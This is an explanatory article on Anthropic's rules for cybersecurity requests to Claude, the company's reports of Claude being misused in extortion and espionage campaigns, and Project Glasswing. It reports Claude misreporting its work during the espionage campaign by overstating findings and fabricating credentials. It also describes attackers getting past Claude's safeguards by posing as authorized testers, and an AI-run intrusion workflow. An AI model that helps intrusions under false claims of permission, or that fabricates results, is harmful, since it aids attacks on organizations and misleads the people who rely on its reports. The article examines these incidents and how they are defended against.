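# Anthropic's rules on cybersecurity requests to Claude, and the misuse reports behind them

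## What do Anthropic's rules allow and forbid in computer security?

Claude is a family of large language models that the American company Anthropic develops and sells. The models write and analyze software, and in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they also run commands on a computer. These abilities are useful both to people who protect computer systems and to people who break into them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, also known as the Acceptable Use Policy, contains the binding rules for customers. It applies to everyone who sends input to the company's products, including those who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another firm's software. What the rules allow in computer security depends on whether the system's owner has given permission.

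Suppose a bank hires a security tester to attack its online customer portal. The tester finds that the portal runs an outdated file-upload component with a known flaw, and asks Claude for a program that uses the flaw to take control of the server. A criminal targeting the same bank could find the same component and make the same request, and the same program would work for both. Only the tester has a signed contract for the work, but Claude won't know about it unless the tester mentions it, and the criminal could claim to have one too.

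The flaw in this story is called a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system's security. The program is an exploit, meaning code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The tester does penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A team that does this is often called a red team. The owner's permission is called authorization, and it doesn't have to be a contract. In a bug bounty, for example, an organization pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities to it within set rules. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets similar terms, usually without payment. Work that serves both attackers and defenders, such as the bank exploit, is called dual use.

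### The 2024 text

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6, 2024, had no section on computer security. Its bans on hacking were under the heading on privacy and identity, next to the rules on personal data. One covered compromising security or gaining unauthorized access to computer systems, including by spoofing (posing as a trusted sender or device) and social engineering (deceiving people into giving access). Another covered violating the "security, integrity, or availability" of any network, device or application. This general-purpose language had appeared almost unchanged in a September 2023 version, under the heading on abusive or fraudulent content.

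Anthropic's rules listed malware, software designed to do harm, under fraud, alongside spam and payday loans. That clause covered only content for scams, phishing or malware "that can result in direct financial or psychological harm." A separate section on critical infrastructure barred unauthorized access to systems such as voting machines and healthcare databases.

The 2024 text made no exception for security research. The word "unauthorized" qualified access, so the contract helped the bank's tester there. But a working exploit also compromises the portal's security, and the clause on security, integrity and availability did not mention consent. On a literal reading, the tester broke the rules by attacking a client's server at the client's request. One could answer that a client who orders a test suffers no violation, which is surely what Anthropic meant, but the tester would have had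 to infer that.

The 2024 text barred jailbreaking, the practice of steering a model past its own restrictions, unless the user had "an authorized use-case approved by Anthropic." This exception resembles penetration testing, where a system's owner authorizes an attack on it, because Anthropic owns Claude. Anthropic had not written an equivalent exception for attacks that other owners authorize on their own systems.

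### The 2025 text

Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, published on August 15, 2025, introduced a section on compromising computers, networks and infrastructure. The new text took effect on September 15. The news article *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* gives the section's title as "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems" and lists bans on finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, creating or distributing malware, and developing tools for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline by flooding it with traffic.

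In the announcement, Anthropic added that it continued to support uses that strengthen cybersecurity, "such as discovering vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent." But an announcement summarizes a policy without amending it, so this sentence does not show whether the binding section contained an exception of its own. The news article does not settle the point either, because its paraphrase of the bans does not mention permission, and paraphrases often drop qualifiers. The sources establish only that by August 2025 Anthropic publicly treated the owner's consent as the line between forbidden work and work it supports, and that the section's heading did not yet mention authorization.

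Along with the new section, the company published help-center guidance for agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of forbidden conduct. The ban on installing malware, backdoors or monitoring software applies only to doing so "without authorization," but the ban on commands that attempt privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than one started with) has no such qualifier. Privilege escalation is an ordinary step in a penetration test, and few people would call it worse than installing a backdoor. The heading above both examples refers to unauthorized access, so the ban on privilege escalation probably covers only unauthorized attempts. Anthropic also stated in the announcement that the guidance does not replace or supersede the policy, so a tester with a contract can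 rely on the policy's own terms.

### The text in force since November 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026. Its computer security section is now headed "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems Without Authorization" and lists eight bans, six of which include a qualifier about permission.

| What Anthropic forbids | Permission in the clause itself |
|---|---|
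| Discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities | "without authorization of the system owner" |
| Gaining access or escalating privileges, by technical attack or social engineering | "unauthorized" |
| Creating or installing tools that intercept communications or monitor devices | "without authorization of the system owner" |
| Developing persistent remote access tools that work below normal security levels, such as altered firmware | "unauthorized" |
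| Creating automated tools that compromise many systems at scale | "without authorization" |
| Bypassing security controls such as logins or endpoint protection | "without authorization" |
| Creating or distributing malware, ransomware or other malicious code | none |
| Conducting denial-of-service attacks, or developing tools for them or for managing botnets (networks of hijacked machines) | none |

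Unlike the 2024 text, the section states below the list that it "does not prohibit security research, testing, or tool development" on systems that the user owns or operates, with the authorization of the system's owner, or within the scope of an authorized bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy. The activity must also comply with the law. The bank's tester had to infer this permission from the 2024 text and now has it in writing.

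The exception applies only to its own section. Critical infrastructure still has separate rules, and Anthropic has broadened their examples. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a record on a site that tracks companies' terms, preserves the April 2026 wording, which named voting machines, healthcare databases and financial markets. The current text refers to election, healthcare and financial systems in general. It bans "unauthorized access" to these systems, so a hospital can still hire a penetration tester. The neighboring ban on facilitating the disruption of infrastructure does not include the word "unauthorized," so a test that might knock out a working power grid or medical device would be hard to defend even with a contract.

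Anthropic also separated the rules from the systems that enforce them. Its products include real-time safeguards, which are automated classifiers that inspect requests and outputs and can block them. Under the 2026 text, "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation." An answer from Claude doesn't prove that the rules permit the work, either. People whose legitimate work is blocked may apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security workers access with fewer blocks.

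The threshold for sanctions, by contrast, has dropped. In 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to throttle, suspend or terminate access if it learned that a user had violated the policy. It can now act if it suspects that a user may have done so, though it has added warnings to the possible responses. Authorized and criminal attacks can look the same in a log, so authorized work can easily raise suspicion, and the policy doesn't specify how ordinary users should document permission. Users are responsible either way, including for every action their agents take through tools, browsers or connected systems.

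### The current wording applied to particular cases

The rules clearly allow users to run a vulnerability scan, an automated check for known flaws, on their own server. The exception covers systems "you own or operate," so an administrator may also scan an employer's machine that they look after. The rules permit the request, but Claude's safeguards may still block the work. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) retells the experience of a software engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. Claude found one that a single line of code would fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. This is one person's account, and he did not name the Claude model involved. Cornelißen's explanation, which fits the bank example well, is that a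 filter cannot check who owns the project and reacts to requests that resemble an attack.

Bug bounty work is also permitted, but only "within the scope" of the bounty. Suppose a retailer's bounty covers its web shop but not its payment server. A researcher may use Claude to probe the shop. If a flaw in the shop opens a path to the payment server and the researcher follows it, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities without authorization applies again, even though the researcher's intentions haven't changed. Claude would need the text of the bounty rules to notice the difference, and would still have to trust that the user had pasted in the right ones.

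Anthropic's rules forbid scanning a stranger's website for vulnerabilities without permission. The clause covers discovering vulnerabilities as well as exploiting them, so it applies even to a volunteer who plans to report the flaw to the site's owner and ask for nothing in return. Security researchers who do such work in the public interest may find this harsh. A website owner who publishes a disclosure policy has in effect given permission in advance, so the exception for permitted work covers any scan that the policy's terms allow.

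Much vulnerability research falls between these cases, because the researcher downloads someone else's program and attacks a copy on their own machine. The software's author has not given permission, but the policy refers to the owner of the *system*, who here is the researcher. On a plain reading, the policy allows this work if it breaks no law. A clause on this situation would have helped, because the wording leaves room for a stricter view. The ban covers flaws in "applications" as well as in networks, and an application's author might claim to be the owner in question.

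The wording of the rules is least clear on malware written for an authorized exercise. Suppose the bank wants to know whether its staff would notice ransomware, software that encrypts files so that its operator can demand payment, and asks its red team to write a sample for a sealed-off network. The ban on creating malware doesn't mention permission, but the section's heading does, and the closing exception covers "tool development" with the owner's authorization. Red teams regard such a sample as a tool, so this section permits the exercise.

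The exception is still loosely worded. It protects tool development "conducted on systems you own or operate," which could also describe a criminal writing ransomware on his own computer. Anthropic plainly means the system that the tool will attack. The condition that the activity comply with the law helps exclude the criminal, but laws differ from country to country.

A second difficulty for the red team is that the section on fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices separately bans generating content for phishing, social engineering or malware, with no exception. The 2024 wording tied that ban to financial or psychological harm, but the current wording does not. An exercise the bank has ordered defrauds nobody, so it probably falls outside a section about fraud. But Anthropic wrote an exception for "authorized security research" into its section on surveillance, which makes the lack of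 one in the fraud section harder to explain as a matter of style. The uncertainty is greater for simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own employees fake messages to see who clicks. The policy does not clearly allow it, because the computer section does not mention phishing by name and the fraud section expressly includes websites that imitate real ones.

Both the 2024 and the 2026 texts allow Anthropic to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities," if the company judges the contractual limits and safeguards adequate. The clause does not mention hacking, but it could matter there because a police force or an intelligence service may have legal power to enter a system without the owner's consent. For such a customer, legal authority could replace the owner's permission, though the public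 text does not show whether any contract allows this.

### The order of events

Anthropic gave two reasons for the computer section when it announced the change in August 2025. One was the rapid progress of agents, including its own Claude Code and Computer Use, a feature that lets Claude operate a user's computer directly. The other was its first threat intelligence report, *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude: March 2025*, which it cited for the risks of abuse at scale, malware creation and cyberattacks. The two misuse cases that later drew the most attention, an extortion campaign and a state-linked espionage campaign, became public only after the announcement, so the section was not a response to publicity about them. Anthropic may still have known about the extortion case while it was drafting the section.

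The origin of the 2026 wording is less obvious. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. It names new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, but doesn't mention hacking. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists nine areas of change for teams that build products on Claude, from robotics to elections, and computer security is not among them. ConductAtlas, which uses a language model to generate its summaries, did identify the Cyber Verification Program as an addition. If the explicit exception for authorized research is one of the clarifications, Anthropic already considered such work permitted, which is consistent with what it wrote about the owner's consent a year earlier.

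## What did the misuse reports show, and how solid are they?

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse of Claude and publishes some of the cases it finds. It gives each actor a code beginning with GTG, short for Generative Threat Group. GTG-2002, a lone criminal, ran the 2025 extortion campaign, and GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, ran the espionage campaign. Almost all the public information about both campaigns comes from Anthropic, which had the logs.

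### Extortion by GTG-2002

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described the extortion case, in which one criminal used Claude Code to break into organizations, steal their data and demand money for keeping it private. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic counted at least 17 organizations in about a month but described them as "potentially" affected, so the number of serious breaches may be lower.

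This criminal threatened to expose victims' data rather than encrypting it as a ransomware gang would. Anthropic called the case "vibe hacking," a term for attacks in which someone gives an AI agent a goal and leaves much of the detail to it. The criminal gave Claude standing instructions and preferences, and Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped during live intrusions, and extracted and sorted the data. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic put the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one passage, but wrote in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It did not report whether anyone paid.

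The ransom notes and attack summaries printed in the report are simulations. This protects the victims, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the evidence.

Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier and another detection method for this type of activity. It also gave "key partners" technical indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as file hashes and server addresses, that defenders can use to tell whether an attacker has reached their systems.

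### Espionage by GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts and notifying affected organizations. It published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in November. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some retellings did not distinguish targets from confirmed intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opened by describing a breach of at least 30 organizations.

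People chose the targets and built a software framework that passed tasks to Claude and tracked the results. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared exploits. A person had to approve the move to active exploitation. Inside a network, Claude collected login credentials, and a person authorized their use to reach further systems. Claude sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, and a person made the final decision on what to take and keep. According to Anthropic's shorter post of the same title (2025), people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

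Anthropic credited Claude with 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this figure on the tempo, volume and pattern of the activity, but published no formula. At the peak, requests came several times a second, faster than a person could issue them. Anthropic also noticed a large gap between the data going into Claude and the text coming out, which it took as a sign that Claude was analyzing stolen material instead of writing explanations for a human reader. These are good signs that software was feeding Claude its tasks, but weaker evidence of how the work divided between Claude, the framework and the ordinary open-source testing tools the group connected to it.

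It also isn't clear what the percentage is a percentage of. In the full report, Anthropic applied it to "tactical" work, but in the shorter post, it applied it to the whole campaign. The second version is hard to defend if the campaign includes building the framework. The figure also doesn't seem to measure time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Pairing the low ends of those ranges, and then the high ends, gives a human share of about 3 to 5 percent of the time, well below the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic estimated. It is safer to say that Claude did most of the hands-on work than to give an exact share.

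The shorter post originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing, so it still supports the claim of automation, but the error concerned one of the main facts behind that claim.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is one of the more believable parts of the account, because Anthropic sells Claude and has little reason to invent flaws in it.

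### The dispute over the November report

Criticism began within a day. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections." A specialist who writes as djnn made similar objections in a post that The Stack quoted, saying that Anthropic had not identified the tools or the stolen information and that outsiders could verify little of the report. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the public.

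Klein's answer is reasonable on protection, at least for organizations covered by those agreements, but a chemical manufacturer outside them still could not search its own systems for the intruders. Private sharing also doesn't help the public judge the account unless a recipient reports what it found.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that it remained unknown which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling." She also wanted to know how often humans had intervened and where the model had failed. Klein's remarks to CyberScoop partly answer these questions. People built the framework, which he described as the hardest part of the system. Once it existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Klein estimated that the work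 would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

On that account, AI mainly saved labor, which is compatible with Beaumont's point that the techniques were old. A group that can attack many organizations with the staff it once needed for a few is more dangerous, even if its techniques are familiar. But the figure of ten is Klein's estimate, and CyberScoop reported no comparison to support it.

Other skeptics wondered why Claude had cooperated at all. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can." Part of Anthropic's explanation is that both GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 posed as authorized testers. Honest testers can truthfully make the same claim, so this does not explain why criminals would get better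 results with it. Some of the difference may arise because attackers who gave up after a refusal would not have become case studies.

The attribution to China rests on evidence that Anthropic has only partly disclosed. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are easy to fake and common to many other people, so the attribution depends mostly on the overlaps, which the public cannot inspect. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could build its own. She suggested that the group had wanted to be seen, though it may simply have preferred the better tool.

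Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. He told a US senator that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture, which means bending rules to favor the firms they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic said its purpose was to help others strengthen their defenses. In the report, it recommended threat sharing, better detection and stronger safeguards across AI platforms, and did not ask for new legislation or a ban on open models. LeCun also worked for a competitor that had released open models. Anthropic may still have had a political motive, but that would not show that the intrusions were invented.

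LeCun was right that politicians would take notice. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify at a December hearing, and the committee based its description of the operation on Anthropic's report. Readers can mistake this kind of repetition for independent confirmation.

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, a page in the widely used ATT&CK catalog of attackers' tactics and techniques, breaks the operation into 26 entries for particular techniques. In the machine-readable version, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, the only source for each of these entries is Anthropic's November report. MITRE cites a second reference only for its opening summary. The page usefully translates Anthropic's account into the vocabulary defenders use, but it adds no independent evidence about what the attackers did. MITRE was slightly more cautious about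 who they were, writing of a "likely China nexus" where Anthropic had expressed high confidence in state sponsorship.

### The same model in more hands

Anthropic addressed the complaint about indicators by including public indicators of compromise in its next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report, from September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that security experts had largely applauded the report.

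Anthropic's main finding was that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, while AI agents did much of the work in between. Klein had called the framework the hardest part to build in 2025. By 2026, anyone could download public frameworks that reproduced much of it, and several groups in the report used them.

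| Actor | Anthropic's description | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-linked espionage | More than 20 organizations targeted |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group; two members were undergraduates | About 50 organizations targeted |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | In one theft, over 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 corporate tenants in about 34 hours |
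| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor | About 30 AI companies attacked in about four days |
| GTG-50029 | A single French-speaking hacktivist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 tracked targets |

The table mixes attempts with successes because Anthropic reported the cases that way. Anthropic's descriptions of the actors also lose detail when summarized. For example, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributed the GTG-10007 operation to two undergraduates, but Anthropic had identified them as two operators in a larger group.

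The hacktivist, GTG-50029, is the best evidence for the spread to individuals. GTG-50029 targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, and built a search service that exposed people linked to a political movement. Anthropic attributed all of this to one person. The ShinyHunters affiliates are more striking for their speed. One of them stole a developer's access token and, about three hours later, had administrator rights over everything the victim kept in the cloud. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties from the same companies they were extorting.

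Anthropic conceded much of what Beaumont had argued. The attacks relied on familiar methods such as phishing, stolen credentials and unpatched systems. None depended on an entirely new technique, although some attackers found previously unknown vulnerabilities. The cost of carrying out such attacks had changed. Anthropic also warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

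GTG-50029 ran for a month on API keys (the credentials that let software use a model) that it had stolen from Anthropic's customers, so its activity appeared under the names of legitimate users. Bans, one of Anthropic's remedies, work less well against someone who can switch to another stolen key, and they may fall on the victim of the theft.

The Russian-linked case, GTG-20006, has the best outside support. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The actor's main targets were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and companies that supply military drones. AI helped at every stage, from choosing whom to approach to organizing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the actor's malware, AI agents rebuilt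 it until the products no longer detected it. People made the individual targeting decisions and stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows.

The group also compromised at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach travelers. Microsoft (2026) had described this campaign in July, before Anthropic's report. Microsoft observed the manipulated network traffic and the malware directly, attributed both to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, and found that AI supported "a significant portion of these operations." It credited the security firm ReliaQuest with an earlier report on part of the activity.

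There is no comparable account of GTG-1002 from the victims' side. Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their collaboration, so its evidence is not wholly independent of Anthropic's. It also covers only part of what Anthropic described. The hotel campaign is well supported, but the claims that drone software and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African agency were stolen depend more heavily on Anthropic's word.

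All the cyber cases in the September report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or on its Mythos-class models. The Mythos-class models have the strongest cyber abilities, and Anthropic first offered them in 2026 to selected organizations only. Anthropic said Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Restricted access could also explain the lack of cases, because fewer people had the chance to misuse these models. The finding also covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

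### What the reports can prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something is possible. If Anthropic read its logs correctly, a lone criminal could use Claude Code to extort many organizations in 2025, and a hacktivist could do comparable work in 2026. Disproving this would require showing that the logs were false or badly misread. The critics of the November report showed that Anthropic had asked for a great deal of trust, but they did not show either of those things.

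The reports give much weaker evidence of how common such attacks are. Anthropic chose the September cases as the "most notable and novel" it had found and wrote that they "aren't typical misuse." Martin pointed out that Anthropic gave no broader figures on how much misuse it was detecting.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to providing a larger sample. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these accounts looked quite unlike GTG-1002. Of the 832, 560 used AI to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one system to another inside a compromised network. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many techniques, but GTG-1002 differed in its orchestration.

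Guru and colleagues also found that the share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to map onto MITRE's catalog, so if investigators collected fuller records on dangerous actors as the year went on, the share would rise even with no change in the wider population. The risk scores came from Anthropic's own system. The increase is a reason for concern, but the 56 percent applies only to the sampled accounts. It is not an estimate of how many malicious users are dangerous, let alone how many security users are malicious.

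Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own platform, not what an attacker does with another company's model or one running on a private machine. It wrote in the November report that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the most advanced models, which is plausible but inferred from Claude alone. With only its own logs, Anthropic can show that a ban ended the use of an account but not that it ended the attack.

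David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, saw a practical problem with faulting Anthropic for these gaps. He wrote that the public knows about the cases only because Anthropic investigated them, and that companies will stop sharing such findings if nobody encourages or requires it. That is a good reason to welcome the reports, and perhaps to adopt standard disclosure rules that would include totals.

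The reports describe in detail a few people who lied to Claude about having permission to attack a system, but they give no estimate of how many others who claimed permission were telling the truth. This omission matters especially for rules that depend on authorization.

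## Why does Anthropic say Claude should help with security work?

Anthropic could have trained Claude to stay out of computer security altogether. It did the opposite, and Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a post from October of that year, sets out its reasons. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs as follows:

- Attackers will have capable AI whatever Anthropic does.
- The abilities that serve an attack also serve defense.
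- Defenders gain if they adopt these abilities early.
- So Anthropic should build the abilities and steer them toward defenders.

Anthropic promised to keep detecting and disrupting attackers, but it called building AI for defenders "the most scalable solution." A month later, in its report on the espionage campaign, it said it keeps releasing models that can be misused this way because the abilities behind such attacks also make Claude crucial for defense. It added that its own investigators had used Claude to analyze the data from the case.

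The October post gave weak evidence that attackers would have AI anyway, because the attackers it described had used Claude and might not have managed without it. Better evidence came from other companies. According to The Stack, the security firm Volexity had concluded with high confidence that a group it believed to be linked to China was using language models, and OpenAI had caught attackers building basic malware with its models.

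The premise is harder to defend for the most advanced abilities. In a draft post that leaked in March 2026, quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic described its unreleased Mythos model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities." While that lead lasted, attackers could not have found the same abilities elsewhere. Anthropic answers that the lead would be short. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. On this view, Anthropic can't keep such abilities from attackers for long, but it can give defenders a head start.

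### From an imaginary bug to real ones

None of this helps defenders unless the models can find real flaws, and made-up ones waste defenders' time because somebody has to check them. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could read source code and identify complex vulnerabilities of the kind sophisticated hacking groups use, with "trivial prompting." Sean Heelan, a security researcher and doctoral student, examined the example and, according to The Stack, Opus appeared to have invented both the bug and the patch for it. Clinton replied that he had written the post for "a broad, non-expert audience" and apologized for the confusion.

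By the fall of 2025 Anthropic had better evidence. A small research team had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and test simulated networks for weaknesses. CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* quotes Anthropic as calling the last skill "basic penetration testing." The team deliberately avoided advanced exploitation and malware writing.

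Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on two outside benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions. Given ten attempts at each, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent, while Sonnet 3.7, released that February, had solved 35.9 percent. CyberGym asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source programs from a short description. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9 percent when Anthropic limited spending to $2 per vulnerability, and 66.7 percent with 30 attempts, at a cost of about $45. It also found previously unknown flaws in 5 percent of the programs with one attempt and in over 33 percent with 30. An attacker or a defender could therefore get much better results from the model by spending a little money on repeated attempts.

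Those scores are now out of date. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source code with little or no prompting. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that language models were finding over 85 percent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym by October.

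The skills Anthropic chose to train in 2025 only partly favored defenders. Attackers also have to find a flaw before they can use it, and CrowdStrike's chief scientist, one of the early testers Anthropic quoted, praised Sonnet 4.5 for "generating creative attack scenarios." Patching favors defenders much more clearly, but the model was still poor at it. Only 15 percent of its patches were equivalent to those human developers had written. The true success rate could be higher, because a flaw often has several valid fixes, or lower, because Claude graded its own work.

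Anthropic also could not keep offensive skill out of its models by declining to train it. In the same post, it described Claude's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities as a byproduct of making generally useful assistants. In 2025 it had found "a critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model, closed much of that gap within months. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which simulate multistep attacks. Anthropic attributed the model's strength in this field to its coding and reasoning skills. It could hardly remove those without making Claude worse at everything else, so it was left with controlling who got access.

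### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on April 7 with partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave about 50 organizations access to search their own software for flaws. In June it announced about 150 more organizations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and other critical industries. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

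Anthropic held the model back because no company, "including Anthropic," had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse, according to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The project also avoids the problem of the bank's tester, because Anthropic doesn't have to judge from a request whether a user has permission if it has already vetted the user's organization and knows whose software the organization maintains.

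After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' findings because Anthropic withheld the details until users had installed the patches.

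Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and gave more detail about the results. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They confirmed 90.6 percent as real flaws but only 62.4 percent as high or critical. This was a big improvement on the imaginary bug of 2024, though the model still rated many flaws as more serious than they were. One real flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that would let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The developers have since patched the flaw.

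### Finding has outrun fixing

By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic gave three explanations: most reports were still early in the 90 days that its disclosure policy gave maintainers, some fixes are released without a public notice and are easy to miss, and Mythos Preview was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem." Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

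Five months later the open-source record looked worse. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings in the firm's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The breakdown below, for November 2, comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

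| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Maintainers had received reports of roughly 5,080 flaws, and the 217 marked fixed are about 4 percent of those, which is very low. Garrity called the result "a staggering failure" but compared the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings that Anthropic claimed in total. That comparison is too harsh because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the larger number counts candidates the model generated. Outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009.

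Many of the reports were recent, as Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger since early September. But before that batch arrived, it had marked only 202 of 2,736 entries as fixed, and it marked just 15 more in the following two months. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most maintainers still had time left, but by November it was acknowledging that it had reported some serious flaws more than 90 days earlier and still not made them public.

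The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck itself attributed 442 CVEs, the standard public records of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 findings. That is three times the ledger's share, but still only about 12 percent.

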